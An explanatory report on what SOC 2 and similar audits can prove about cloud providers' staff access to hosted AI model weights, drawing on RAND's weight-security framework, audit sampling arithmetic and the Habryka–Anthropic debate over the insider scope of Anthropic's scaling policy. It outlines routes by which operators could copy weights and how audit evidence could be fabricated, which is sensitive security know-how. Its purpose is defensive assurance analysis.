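# What independent audits can verify about cloud providers' internal access to hosted AI model weights

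## Who can reach model weights in a cloud, and what an audit is

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers, the companies that train models and own the weights, often keep them on servers that belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Operators, meaning the provider's staff and contractors, administer those servers. Providers tell customers that operators cannot reach customers' content, or can reach it only under controls, which are rules, procedures and technical barriers against unwanted access. Providers cite reports by independent auditors to support this. How much such a report proves depends on how an operator could reach the weights and which of those ways the auditor examined.

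### Why a copy is enough

RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The paper cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, but might be able to work it out from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy.

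Copying the weights also leaves the original files in place, and the model keeps working. Reading the files doesn't look suspicious, because servers read them every time they load the model. The developer finds out only if the reading or the transfer left a trace that someone checks, or if the copy turns up elsewhere. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

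The size of the weights makes them a little harder to steal. Large models fill a terabyte or more, and RAND suggests one arrangement in which researchers run code beside the weights on a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy out. RAND advises discounting such figures heavily, because a thief can store each weight at lower precision, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful. A cap on network traffic also does not prevent someone from physically removing the disk.

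### One set of weights, from storage to deletion

After training, the weights are stored as files in the provider's storage. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless on its own. The key is kept separately in a key service, which decrypts data or releases a key when a server presents the right credentials. The secrecy of the weights then depends on the key service's list of permitted callers. Someone who can add a name to that list can read the weights without breaking any encryption.

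To run the model, a server fetches the encrypted files, has them decrypted and loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The weights are unencrypted there during computation. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call for the accelerator alone to decrypt incoming data and to encrypt it again before the host computer can read any of it. They also call for tamper protection around the chip's cores and memory. They judge that current commercial chips fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still relies on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate the accelerator's memory, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

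Model weights also exist in backups and in checkpoints, intermediate saves from training that people forget. RAND counts taking such less secure copies as a distinct way to steal a model and mentions Uber, whose attackers found backups of user databases in a poorly protected test environment. RAND also knows of several companies that threw out hard drives without destroying the data on them. If the data is encrypted, destroying the key makes every copy encrypted under it unreadable, unless a spare copy of the key survives. Destroying the key has no effect on copies that someone decrypted earlier.

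### Who runs the model

A developer may rent machines from the provider and run its own model on them. The developer's engineers install the software that handles the weights and decide which of their accounts may use the decryption key. The provider manages the hardware, the storage, the key service and the software that divides each physical machine among customers. The developer may instead give the model to the provider, which runs it as a managed service and sells its own customers access. In that case, the provider's engineers write and update the program that loads the decrypted weights. RAND lists deployment by a separate organisation as a distinct environment, alongside training, research, internal use and the developer's public interface.

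This difference affects the evidence available to an auditor as well as the risk. A developer that rents machines has some records of its own, such as its servers' logs. With a managed service, nearly all the evidence an auditor could request comes from the provider.

### How an operator could get in

The simplest way to reach model weights is to log in as an administrator to a machine that holds them decrypted. Providers tend to guard the normal login well. RAND warns about neglected alternatives, such as emergency access that skips the usual authorisation, or an administrator's power to enter another user's account.

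An operator who controls the key service doesn't need that machine, because they can grant themselves the right to decrypt and then read a stored copy. Many experts think the full weights are too large to leak through side channels, which are faint signals such as power draw or radio emissions, but RAND points out that a decryption key is small enough to leak that way.

Operators also deploy software, and an altered version of the program that loads the weights could send the weights elsewhere without anyone logging in. To guard against this, RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, that no one person be able to override this rule, and that the company frequently compare its running software with a protected reference copy.

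Support tools are easier to overlook. A diagnostic tool may copy a machine's memory or open a session on it, and the person using it may work for a contractor. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ reached 366 companies through Okta, a firm that manages logins for other firms. RAND recounts that the group breached Okta through an outside vendor with access to its systems.

Finally, a technician in the data centre can pull a drive or plug in a device. RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against physical access, since an intruder can plant a device that waits until a legitimate user unlocks the data. A USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control cost $180 when RAND wrote. Thiergart and colleagues would allow unescorted entry only to pairs of people who both have the highest internal clearance.

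An outsider who steals an operator's credentials gets the operator's access without needing a disloyal employee's help. This is why RAND treats measures against insiders as partly measures against hackers too.

### Classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. The classes remain current; *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them unchanged and extends the framework to cover research know-how as well as weights.

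| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders, who have fewer resources but far more access | up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
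| OC4 | 100 people with state resources, one year | up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A cloud operator fits best in OC3, though imperfectly. RAND treats insiders as people who work for the organisation under attack, and it classes vendors with access under supply-chain attacks. To the developer, an operator is a bit of both, because the operator has an insider's access but the developer did not hire them and does not screen them.

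At SL1 and SL2, RAND counts storage in a standard cloud provider's guarded data centres as meeting the physical security requirement. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the developer must also defend the weights against the provider. The weights must sit on machines that no other organisation shares, no third-party service may have access to them, and any supplier whose employees could reach them must match the developer's own security. RAND also limits the number of people able to copy the weights to 20. A developer can count its own staff towards that limit, but it cannot see from outside whether the provider's administrators should be counted too.

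Newer work concentrates on the top of the scale. Thiergart and colleagues address defense against OC5 attackers and require a network with no outside connections. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links and restricted physical access. Both designs are for special facilities, which are very different from the commercial clouds that auditors now examine.

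### Not allowed, not able, did not

Three claims about operators are easy to confuse. The first is that operators are *not allowed* to reach the weights. This is a claim about rules, so a written policy is enough to establish it, and it can be true even while an operator is copying the files.

The claim that operators have *no technical means* of reaching the weights is much broader, because it is about the whole system. It covers every login, key, software update, support tool and server room, so one overlooked tool that can reach the weights makes it false. Even if the claim is true at the time of an audit, a later update can make it false.

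The claim that *no access took place* is about the past, and it may be true even of a badly protected system if nobody happened to look. An auditor can establish it only with a record that covers every route to the weights and that operators cannot alter. RAND calls for append-only logs and, at SL4, hardware protection for those logs. If a support tool doesn't write to the log, an empty log is not evidence that nobody used the tool to reach the weights.

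If operators had no means of access throughout a year, none of them gained access that year. But if none gained access, they may still have had the means, and a rule against access doesn't prove that they lacked the means or that none gained access. An audit of the rules therefore cannot replace an audit of the system, though a customer who reads "staff cannot access your data" may not know which audit the provider commissioned.

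### The parts of an audit

*AT Section 101* describes the general form of such an audit. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its text derives from statements of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose own current standards govern SOC 2, the accountants' examination that cloud providers commonly cite.

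The audited company first asserts that its system conforms to certain criteria. It must take responsibility for that assertion and may not base it solely on the auditor's work. The PCAOB requires the criteria to be unbiased, measurable, relevant, and complete enough to omit nothing that would change the conclusion, but the company, or whoever commissions the audit, selects them. In the PCAOB's example, one company may measure customer satisfaction by whether complaints were resolved, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. Similarly, one cloud provider could choose the criterion that a manager approves each operator's login, and another that no operator can read a customer's memory. Both might pass, but customers would learn very different things from the two audits.

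*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a fair picture of how auditors gather evidence about controls at companies that train AI models. To check secure development, the auditor interviews the people in charge, reads the policies, and obtains the population, which here is the full list of models built or changed in the period. The auditor compares that list with job logs and deployment records to find missing models, then inspects the paperwork for a sample. For deployment, the Cloud Security Alliance adds checks on key management and a review of either access logs or the rules for replacing keys. It also tells auditors to collect existing SOC 2 reports, so one audit may rely on another. Comparing the list with the logs catches careless omissions but is weaker against deliberate ones, because both come from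 the same company.

The auditor gives an opinion on whether the assertion meets the criteria. PCAOB expects the auditor to be impartial, neither advocate nor adversary. By contrast, the red team RAND recommends at SL3 consists of outside specialists who receive employee credentials and the system's code, then try to break in as an insider would. An auditor can give an opinion without any such attempt.

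A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and each requires a different test. For example, a cloud provider may require two people to approve every operator login. If an emergency account bypasses this rule, the design is flawed, even if staff always follow the rule otherwise. An expert can find the bypass in a design review by studying how the system works. If there is no bypass but one approver lent a colleague their password, the design is sound but the operation failed. That failure would appear, if at all, only in records of what happened over a period, which is why a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers operation as well as design.

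### Four questions

The value of an audit of internal access depends on what the company claimed, what the auditor examined, who produced the evidence, and what could still be false even if the company passed.

Suppose a provider asserts that every operator login to its production servers has prior approval. The auditor reads the policy, picks some logins from a list of the year's logins that the provider exported from its own system, and finds an approval for each. The assertion may well be true, and the auditor may have done everything the standard requires. But an operator could have changed the key service's list of permitted callers and read a backup without logging in to a production server, so the list of logins would not show it.

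## How a SOC 2 examination tests a cloud provider's control of staff access

Amazon Web Services (AWS) engages the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its controls. A developer that wants evidence about staff access at AWS will usually start with the resulting System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report. According to *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026), the latest edition covers 188 services over the twelve months from April 2025 to March 2026. Staff access is only one of the subjects the auditor has to cover across those services.

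### Which report, which type, which year

According to AWS's *SOC* page, Ernst & Young performs three examinations of AWS. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, so it has little relevance to model weights. SOC 2 covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Its report describes the auditor's tests of each control and their results, and AWS lets customers read it only under a non-disclosure agreement. SOC 3 is a public summary of SOC 2 that includes AWS's statement about its controls and the auditor's opinion, but omits the individual tests and results.

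SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company described its system fairly and designed suitable controls as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period.

AWS describes its main SOC 2 report as Type 2. It has a separate SOC 2 report for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 and is run only by staff who live in the European Union. AWS says this report covers the "design and implementation" of controls, but doesn't mention how well they operated. That sounds like Type 1, though AWS doesn't use the label, and the cloud was too new to have a year of records to test.

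AWS issues its main SOC 2 report twice a year, and each edition covers the previous twelve months, so consecutive editions overlap by six months. As of early October 2026, the Spring edition is the latest. AWS's *Summer 2026 SOC 1 report is now available* (2026) announced a newer report, but only for SOC 1. The next SOC 2 edition, for the year to 30 September, is due in late November, almost eight months after the end of the period the Spring edition covers. AWS publishes a monthly letter to cover the time between reports, but such letters come from the company and carry no auditor's opinion.

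The scope of AWS's SOC reports has grown slowly, from 171 services in the autumn of 2023 to 185 in *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* and 188 in the spring of 2026. AWS now also issues the reports in a machine-readable format (Fischer, 2026, *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available*). Customers' software can process this format more easily, but it adds no tests.

### What the company describes and asserts

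The evidence in a SOC 2 examination starts with the company's own description of its system. OneTrust, a software company, has publicly posted its SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which the auditor examined OneTrust's description and then the design and operation of the "controls stated in the description". If a company doesn't describe a way into its servers and states no control for it, the auditor has nothing to test there unless they notice the omission.

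The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) limits what a company may leave out of the description of its system. The description has to cover the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. The company must also disclose any incident it has identified that arose from faulty controls or seriously breached its commitments. The report might therefore have to include a theft of model weights, but only if the company knew about it.

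Management then makes an assertion about its controls. In AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), management confirms "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that its controls were effective from October 2023 to September 2024 in giving "reasonable assurance" that AWS met its service commitments and system requirements. Management also acknowledges that it selected the categories and criteria itself. The assertions in AWS (2017) and AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2019) each covered security, availability and confidentiality over six months. By 2024 AWS had added privacy and extended the period to a year.

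The auditor measures the controls against the provider's commitments, so the result depends on how those commitments are worded. AWS commits to designing its systems to "appropriately restrict unauthorized internal and external access to data". An operator who reads a customer's file with proper authorisation doesn't breach that commitment. AWS also writes that "access to a customer's content is restricted to authorized parties", but doesn't list those parties. According to the same document, employees may make content inaccessible after a legal order or in a case of abuse, AWS may hand content over in response to a binding government demand, and outside companies, whose security AWS reviews every year, process content for some services. AWS is claiming that nobody gets access without permission, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can get access, so all of these cases are compatible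 with its assertion.

AWS makes a stronger claim about encryption keys. Its key service, KMS, handles keys inside hardened security modules, which are specialised cryptographic devices, and AWS states that "AWS employees have no tools to retrieve KMS keys from these hardened security modules". This claim is about what employees are technically able to do, but it covers only retrieving the keys. An operator could still have the service decrypt a file, and AWS is more cautious about that risk. It requires several people to take part in any change to the modules' software, and says this minimises the possibility of a change that would allow unauthorised use of customers' keys.

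### Whether the weights are in scope

AWS defines customer content to include software and data that a customer transfers to AWS for storage or processing in connection with that customer's account. Weights that a developer keeps in its own AWS storage seem to fit this definition easily.

The examination's coverage is less clear for a model that a developer supplies to Amazon Bedrock, the managed service through which AWS sells access to models from Amazon and other companies. AWS lists Bedrock among the services in scope in 2024, but states in its description of Bedrock that the foundation models (the large general-purpose models the service offers) are "not included in the design of the controls described in this SOC report". AWS doesn't explain the exclusion. It may mean only that the auditor did not assess how the models behave, or it may mean that the controls protecting the weights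 also fall outside the examination. The developer would need to check whether the current SOC 2 report contains the same exclusion and ask AWS what it covers.

Lists of services can also mislead because parts of a listed service may be excluded or not yet tested. In its list for ISO certification, a separate audit programme, AWS (2026) includes Bedrock but excludes Bedrock Marketplace, a catalogue of additional models. On its general scope page, AWS says it considers every generally available feature of a listed service in scope unless excluded, and that testing follows "at the next opportunity for assessment". A feature can therefore count as in scope for months before an auditor tests it.

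The customer is also responsible for some controls. *Learning from the AWS SOC 2 Report*, by the compliance software vendor Secureframe, notes that the AWS report includes "complementary user entity controls", the measures that AWS assumes its customers take. A clean opinion on AWS doesn't help a developer that gives half its own staff permission to use the decryption key. The audited company may also exclude a supplier's controls from the audit, which accountants call a carve-out.

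### The criteria for access

The auditor judges the provider's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Thirty-three of these, called the common criteria, apply to every SOC 2 examination that covers security. Eight of the common criteria, grouped as CC6, cover logical access (access through software) and physical access. Each of the eight is relevant to at least one way an operator could reach model weights.

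| Criterion | What the company must do | What could otherwise happen to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Protect its information assets with access-control software and a suitable architecture | An operator logs in to a server, or obtains a key |
| CC6.2 | Authorise people before giving them credentials, and withdraw credentials that they should no longer have | A former employee's account still works |
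| CC6.3 | Grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, with regard to least privilege and separation of duties | An operator adds their own name to the key service's list |
| CC6.4 | Restrict entry to data centres, backup stores and similar places | A technician pulls a drive |
| CC6.5 | Keep protecting equipment until nobody can recover data from it | Someone reads a discarded drive |
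| CC6.6 | Defend against threats from outside the system | A hacker uses an operator's stolen password |
| CC6.7 | Restrict and protect the transmission, movement and removal of information | An operator copies the weights to another network |
| CC6.8 | Prevent or detect unauthorised and malicious software | An altered program sends the weights elsewhere |

Least privilege means people get only the access their work requires. Separation of duties means one person can't carry out every step of a sensitive action, such as both requesting and approving their own access. Two criteria from other groups are also relevant. CC7.2 covers monitoring the system for signs of trouble, and CC8.1 covers authorising and testing software changes.

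These criteria describe results, and the company chooses the controls meant to produce them. The AICPA publishes "points of focus" as guidance, but a company doesn't have to satisfy every one. To meet CC6.3, one provider might let 500 engineers keep permanent access to production servers if a manager approves each one and reviews the list every quarter. Another might give nobody permanent access and issue permissions that expire after an hour. An auditor could find that both met the criterion. An engineer at the first provider would have far more opportunity to copy a model, and a customer could discover the difference only by reading the controls in the SOC 2 report.

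AWS publishes some of its controls. For example, it states that it follows guidelines from NIST, the American standards institute, for wiping storage devices, and that no production device leaves its control until this process is complete. This addresses the careless disposal that RAND described. Only customers who have signed the agreement can see how Ernst & Young tested the control and on how many drives.

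### Four ways to test one control

Suppose a provider states that a manager approves each grant of administrator access to production servers before it takes effect, and that the system removes the access within a day after the person leaves. Auditors have four basic methods for testing this control.

*Inquiry* means asking people. The auditor might ask an administrator how a new engineer gets access, then separately ask a colleague whether anyone can get in without approval when a server fails. These conversations are the most likely way to discover an emergency account that is missing from the written procedure. But they depend on the staff's honesty and knowledge, and under the AICPA's guidance, inquiry alone isn't enough to show that a control worked.

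In *observation*, the auditor watches the control operate. For example, the auditor might watch a production server reject a login attempt by an engineer who lacks approval. This is direct evidence that the control worked, but only on one server, on one afternoon, with staff who knew that an auditor was present.

*Inspection* is the examination of records, settings or physical objects, and it tends to account for much of the work. The auditor opens the request ticket for a grant of access and checks whether someone with the right authority approved it before the permission took effect. The auditor can also inspect the program that enforces the rule and confirm that it rejects a request with no approval. For a fully automated control, auditors often test only one request of each kind and then check that nobody changed the program improperly during the year. They reason that the software will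 treat every request of the same kind alike.

*Reperformance* means that the auditor repeats the company's work and compares the results. To test the removal of access, the auditor compares the personnel department's list of people who left with the accounts that remained active, to identify those that should have been closed. If the company's own check found no late removals and the auditor finds four, the company's check is faulty. Reperformance takes longer than inspection because the auditor has to obtain the underlying data rather than rely on a signed note that someone completed the review.

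All four methods test the stated control, so the auditor has to look for any route for staff access that the provider left out, such as an unlisted diagnostic tool, earlier, when judging the description and the design. Auditors normally do this by following a request through the system from start to finish and asking which systems hold customers' content. This takes technical skill, and the result depends a good deal on whether the company's inventory of its own tools is complete.

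### Whether the list is complete

Before drawing a sample, the auditor needs the population, in this case a list of every grant of administrator access during the year. The provider usually produces this list. AT-C section 205, an AICPA standard that AWS cites for its examinations, requires auditors to evaluate whether information from the company they are examining is reliable enough for their purpose and, where necessary, to obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete.

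To check the list of access grants for accuracy, the auditor picks grants from it and looks for them in the live system. This exposes entries that are wrong or invented. It cannot reveal grants missing from the list, so to check completeness, the auditor picks accounts with administrator access from the live system and looks for them on the list.

The auditor should also read the query that produced the list. A query that filters for "employees" would omit every contractor. A query limited to requests made through the ticket system would omit any permission that an administrator granted directly, which is the kind of grant an auditor would most like to see. A list of new grants also omits anyone who received access before the year began and kept it throughout, so the auditor needs a second list of everyone who held access at a given time.

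A common piece of evidence is a screenshot that shows the query, the date and the number of rows. If the screenshot shows 1,200 rows and the exported spreadsheet contains 1,150, the auditor knows to ask about the other 50. But the screenshot doesn't establish that the query ran on the right database or that this database records every grant of access. Anyone who can edit the spreadsheet after the export could also replace one row with another without changing the total, and the screenshot itself can be altered.

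It is better for the auditor to watch the query run, in person or over a shared screen, provided that the auditor receives the file directly at the end. Independent extraction is better still. The auditor has read-only access to the permission system, writes the query, chooses when to run it and saves the result without passing it through the provider's staff, so the provider can't tailor the query or edit the output.

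Even an auditor who queries the permission database independently can extract only what the system recorded, so a grant that never reached the database will be missing from the results. To find such a grant, the auditor needs to compare the results with a separate record, such as the servers' own login records or the key service's log. AWS states that it logs every request to the key service's APIs and makes the entries available to the key's owner, so a developer can keep its own copy of that one log.

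### What a sample of 25 can miss

If a provider granted administrator access 1,200 times in a year, an auditor might inspect 25 of those grants, chosen at random. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any audit of AWS, though 25 is a common sample size for a control that people perform at least daily.

If 12 of the 1,200 grants (1%) were improper, the auditor would have about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of drawing 25 proper grants and finding nothing wrong. This treats the draws as independent, which makes almost no difference with a list this long. If only one grant were improper, the auditor would have about a 2% chance (25 in 1,200) of drawing it.

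| Improper grants among the 1,200 | Share of the list | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% | 7% |
| 60 | 5% | 28% |
| 12 | 1% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 98% |
| None on the list, but others missing from it | 0% | 100% |

If all 25 sampled grants are proper, the auditor can be 90% confident that fewer than about 9% of the grants on the list were improper, which could still be roughly 100 grants. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 12 improper grants, the auditor would need to sample around 265. If only one grant were improper, the auditor would need to sample 1,140, nearly the entire list, for the same chance of catching it.

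Auditors can reasonably answer that they sample to find out whether a control works, not to catch every violation. A control that fails one time in ten doesn't work, and a sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one failure. If the auditors have also inspected the approval program, watched it refuse an unapproved request and verified that nobody tampered with it during the year, the 25 tickets serve mainly as confirmation. A program that nobody can bypass would have stopped the improper grant whether or not the auditor sampled it.

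Repeated audits are also quite good at exposing persistent carelessness. If 1% of access grants were improper year after year and the auditor drew a new sample of 25 in each of ten audits, the chance of missing the problem every time would be about 8%. Repeated audits give much less protection against an operator who obtains improper access once, copies the weights and never does it again.

This difference matters more for model weights than for many of the things accountants check. A few wrong invoices may hardly affect the accounts of a company that bills thousands of customers. But a single operator with improper access for one night could take an entire model, and proper approval of the other 1,199 grants would not reduce the harm.

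Since the records are digital, an auditor could use software to compare all 1,200 grants with the approval records, which would remove the sampling problem. It would not change the last row of the table, because a grant missing from the list would also be missing from the comparison. A provider that wants to show that its staff did not reach customers' content would probably benefit more from a more complete list than from a larger sample.

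### Exceptions and the opinion

If one of the 25 tickets has no approval, the auditor will ask why and may extend the sample to see whether the failure was isolated. At 90% confidence, one failure in 25 is compatible with an overall failure rate of nearly 15%. In a Type 2 report, the auditor describes the exception beside the test and states how many items were tested and how many failed. If there were no exceptions, the auditor doesn't have to disclose the sample size, so a customer who reads "no exceptions noted" may not know whether the auditor looked at 25 tickets or 250.

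An exception doesn't necessarily change the auditor's opinion, because the company's other controls may still have satisfied the criterion. If a quarterly review found the unapproved engineer and removed the access, the auditor may decide that the controls as a whole were good enough. The auditor's table may not show how long the engineer had access or what they did with it, which are both important to a customer worried about model weights. AWS writes that when it investigates a possible security incident, it determines improper access to content "to the extent possible". Incomplete logs would limit any company's investigation in this way.

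The auditor concludes with one of four results. An unqualified opinion means the description was fair and the controls were suitable and worked, in all important respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for some part, such as a criterion the company failed to meet. An adverse opinion means the problems were both serious and widespread. The auditor disclaims an opinion if they could not get enough evidence to form one.

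An auditor can issue an unqualified opinion despite finding several exceptions, and a SOC 3 report doesn't show them. The public therefore can't tell whether a provider's auditor found nothing or found six lapses in staff access and judged them tolerable. Customers with access to the SOC 2 report can, and a developer choosing a host for its weights would do well to read the CC6 results before the opinion.

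### Reasonable assurance and fraud

In a SOC 2 report, management asserts that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments, and the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that this assertion is right. The AICPA describes the auditor's level of assurance as high but not absolute, and doesn't attach a percentage to it. Even with a favourable opinion, neither the company nor the auditor guarantees that no operator gained improper access.

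In the AICPA's model wording for the opinion, the auditor warns that every system of internal control has inherent limitations, including human error and the possibility that someone circumvents a control. The second of these covers an operator who sets out to steal a model, which is the event a developer fears most. The auditor also warns against projecting the conclusion into the future, since conditions may change and people may stop following the rules.

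AT-C section 205 requires the auditor to consider whether fraud might have made the assertion materially wrong, ask appropriate people whether they know of any actual, suspected or alleged fraud, and look into unusual relationships in the evidence. If the auditor finds signs of fraud, they must respond. For example, a batch of approval tickets with the same timestamp should prompt further questions.

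The AICPA expects professional scepticism from auditors but allows them to accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. They don't routinely send documents for forensic analysis. This works reasonably well against one dishonest operator, because other people's records are likely to contradict the operator's claims. It works much less well if the people who prepare the evidence take part in the deception and make the tickets, the list and the screenshot agree.

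Before signing the report, the auditor also obtains a letter in which management states that it has supplied all relevant information and disclosed any known fraud. The letter makes managers answerable for what they told the auditor, but it is also more evidence that the company produced about itself.

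## Anthropic's weights on other companies' servers

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies of the weights are therefore stored in data centres belonging to three companies that also develop their own models. In November 2025 a critic argued that this arrangement probably broke a security promise Anthropic had published. Anthropic's staff disagreed, and much of the argument was about whether the promise covered the hosts' employees.

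### What Anthropic promised

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The 2025 version matches dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and described the safeguards in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model needed the safeguards.

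Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks from unknown software flaws.

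Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. The promise had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and any insider working for a state. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

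The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has neither. The labels therefore depend on access, not skill, so a skilled hacker in the sales department would count as a basic insider. Anthropic promised robust controls only against basic insiders, the insiders least able to take the weights.

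Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. Its scenarios for weapons of mass destruction involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (wording that defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also wrote that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. Both reasons depend on theft being rare, because a single thief could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online.

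The standard also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment with different safeguards. In its May report, Anthropic covers this in one table entry, which states that partners must implement equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logging, access approval, penetration testing and protection against insider threats. The entry contains no evidence that partners have implemented these controls, and no auditor's name.

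### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. His argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has four premises. The first concerns the wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the other three concern the companies that host its weights.

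He started from the attackers Anthropic had promised to protect against, which included corporate espionage teams. In his view, any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft counted. He thought these companies were unlikely to be among the ten or so exceptionally capable groups that Anthropic had excluded, because a host would not need a new kind of attack to reach its own machines, and because if Amazon and Google were excluded, many other companies would be too, far more than ten.

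Habryka next argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each kept copies of the weights at many ordinary data centres, without the precautions they take in their high-security government clouds. He inferred this from sales pages. Claude was available in many of Amazon's and Google's regions, and on the day he published, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer it too. The inference is reasonable, since a provider that serves a model from a region generally needs the weights there.

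He then supposed that a senior executive at a host wanted the weights. The executive could order staff to alter an entry log, or to fill a request for a new server with a machine they controlled, which would give them practically unlimited physical access. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or entry records that the host could not alter. Even if it did, he added, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right machines.

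Finally, he claimed that a competent team with physical possession of a server could extract the weights without much difficulty, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model. As evidence he cited Anthropic's own paper on what data centres would need to keep a model secret from whoever holds the hardware. Most of those measures were not standard practice, and he inferred from the paper that Anthropic's hosts lacked them.

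If all of this is true, a class of attacker that Anthropic had promised to resist could take the weights. Habryka complained that Anthropic had acted inconsistently with its written promise, though he didn't think it was being especially reckless.

Some readers found the scenario far-fetched, including the entrepreneur Max Hodak, who objected that such a theft would be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which a large company committed a crime with ruinous consequences. He also pointed out that Anthropic had promised protection against classes of attacker regardless of their motivation. That seems to be a correct reading of the policy, although a developer deciding where to keep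 its weights would care a great deal about motive.

### Anthropic's replies

Two people from Anthropic answered in the comments. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

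Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even if their executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton's brief answer was that the May amendment, which put sophisticated insiders out of scope, addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point publicly. He wrote that the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such theft, at least with AI at its current level.

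The amendment narrows Clinton's assurance. If a host's staff are out of scope, Anthropic can apply the ASL-3 standard fully in every cloud without offering any particular protection against the people who run it. A customer who read only the first reply could easily have thought Anthropic was claiming more.

### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky argued that "insider" naturally includes people at other organisations who have authorised access, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. His argument has some merit, because an administrator at Amazon, like one at Anthropic, can reach the machines without breaking in. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work for Anthropic.

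As the exchange went on, it became clear that there were three possible meanings.

| Who is a sophisticated insider? | How many people? | Did Anthropic promise protection against a host's technician with no permission to see the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own employees who have access | 50 to 100, the number Habryka had assumed | Yes |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, whoever employs them | Mostly Anthropic's employees, according to Karnofsky | Yes |
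| Anyone with access to a system that processes the weights | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate | No |

The text gives some support to the narrowest meaning. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the amendment on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. That justification would be hard to apply to thousands of people at other companies. RAND also uses the word in this narrow sense.

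But the definition mentions only access to systems, which suggests the broadest meaning. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He said he had asked around but still wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way, and that he would push for a clearer version.

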